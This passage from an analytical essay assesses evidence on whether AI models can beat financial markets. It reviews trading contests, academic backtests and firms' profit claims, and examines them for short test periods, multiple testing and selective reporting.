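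| Test | Length | Compared with | Result | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, technology shares (ThinkAdvisor) | 2 weeks | Starting money | 6 of 32 results in profit | 10.2 |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | Starting money | From +9.9% to −15.1% | 5.9 |
| Kalshi (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 days | Starting money | From −16.0% to −30.8% | 5.1 |
| Chen and Pu | 158 trading days | Russell 1000 share index | About 50%, against 26% for the index | 2.5 |

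The first three tests were far too short to detect realistic skill. They could still reveal bad habits such as excessive trading, because every trade costs money whatever happens next. A model that buys a contract at 50 cents and can sell it for only 48 has already lost 4% of its stake. Qwen paid trading costs on 1,418 trades in one two-week Alpha Arena contest.

Chen and Pu's result is statistically significant, but its size differs between their text and tables. The abnormal return, after allowing for common explanations of share returns such as company size, is 0.184% a day (t = 2.46) in the text and 0.334% (t = 2.96) in the tables. They also examined several portfolio sizes and rating periods, which made it more likely that they would find a good result by chance. The AI's lowest-rated shares did not do significantly worse than expected. Chen and Pu suggest that bad news is harder to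 interpret online because companies try to disguise it.

Live tests such as *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which covered 50 days of trading, can't include models released later. Wang instead ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times through market data from 2020, 2022 and 2026, hiding company names and dates in many of the runs to limit recall from training data. No run had a significant abnormal return, but a single run could have detected only an advantage of about 14% a year or more. The average abnormal return over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

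The models' choices were about as good as picking a random share from the same industry on the same day. They tended to buy shares with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

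### Profit claims by forecasting firms

Some firms say that their AI already beats the markets. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten relayed the Preseen founder's claim that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, designed so that general rises and falls in the market cancel out. The blog's author believed both claims, but both companies benefit if potential customers believe them.

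If Kalshi's prices were fair, no betting strategy would have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Preseen's claim would be strong evidence of an advantage if the founder added no other money and had no losing accounts. But if a million people each tried it with $35, up to 17 would succeed by luck on average. Preseen's good results at Metaculus, which keeps the scores itself, make skill more plausible, but a trader can also profit by acting faster than others without forecasting better.

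In *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, FutureSearch describes using its AI on 5 August 2025 to forecast the cash flows of every company in the S&P 500. It then built a simulated portfolio that bought the shares that looked most undervalued and bet against those that looked most overvalued. By May 2026, FutureSearch reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an abnormal return of 21% a year. Over nine months, that ratio gives a t-statistic of about 2.7 (3.1 × √0.75), which a portfolio with an expected excess return of zero would reach by chance about once in 270 attempts.

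Many firms are testing AI strategies and each can try many versions, so a once-in-270 result is less impressive than it would be from a single attempt. If 100 worthless strategies ran for a year, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. Gencay had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, design 100 strategies using share prices from 2017 to 2021. The best had a ratio of 1.69 in those years, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares equally. From 2022 to 2025, it returned 4.7% in total, while holding the shares returned 40.8%. In a separate test, even a portfolio with random holdings made 23% over nine years.

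ThinkAdvisor reported a similar pattern across 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. People who hear only about the winners will overestimate AI's ability. Secrecy can lead people to underestimate it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone whose AI trades successfully to keep quiet about it, since competitors could copy the strategy.

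To support its claims, a firm could publish broker or exchange statements for every account it has run, including the failures, with all deposits and fees. It would also need to name its benchmark in advance and disclose how many strategies it had tried. FutureSearch has taken one useful step by publishing its Kalshi forecasts from 26 February 2026 beside that day's prices, so anyone can score them as the events settle.

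### What the three accounts predicted

The strict feedback-loop account and the data-abundance account both imply that AI should predict daily returns better than ten-year ones. Daily returns remain extremely hard to predict, so quick feedback and plentiful data are not enough when noise is high and competitors remove predictable patterns by trading on them. Delay may still matter, because noise and competition could hide the benefit of faster feedback. The task-horizon account can't explain the difficulty, since predicting a share price need not take long.

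Chen and Pu's longer-range ratings come closest here to testing delay. In their tables, the abnormal return on the 20 highest-rated shares falls from 0.334% a day with one-day ratings to 0.181% with three-month ratings. Delay could explain the drop, but the difference is small enough to be luck. Advice based on last night's news also loses value as other traders act on it. The model Mahony describes had the opposite pattern, with better results at five years.

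Company earnings would be a better test of delay than share prices, because traders who predict earnings don't erase the pattern by trading on it. Researchers could compare AI with human analysts on earnings one quarter and three years ahead. Evidence on AI's shorter-range forecasts is thin so far. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with an AI-driven fund, told ThinkAdvisor that ChatGPT had correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. It is hard to tell how much skill that took without knowing how often the more common direction occurred.
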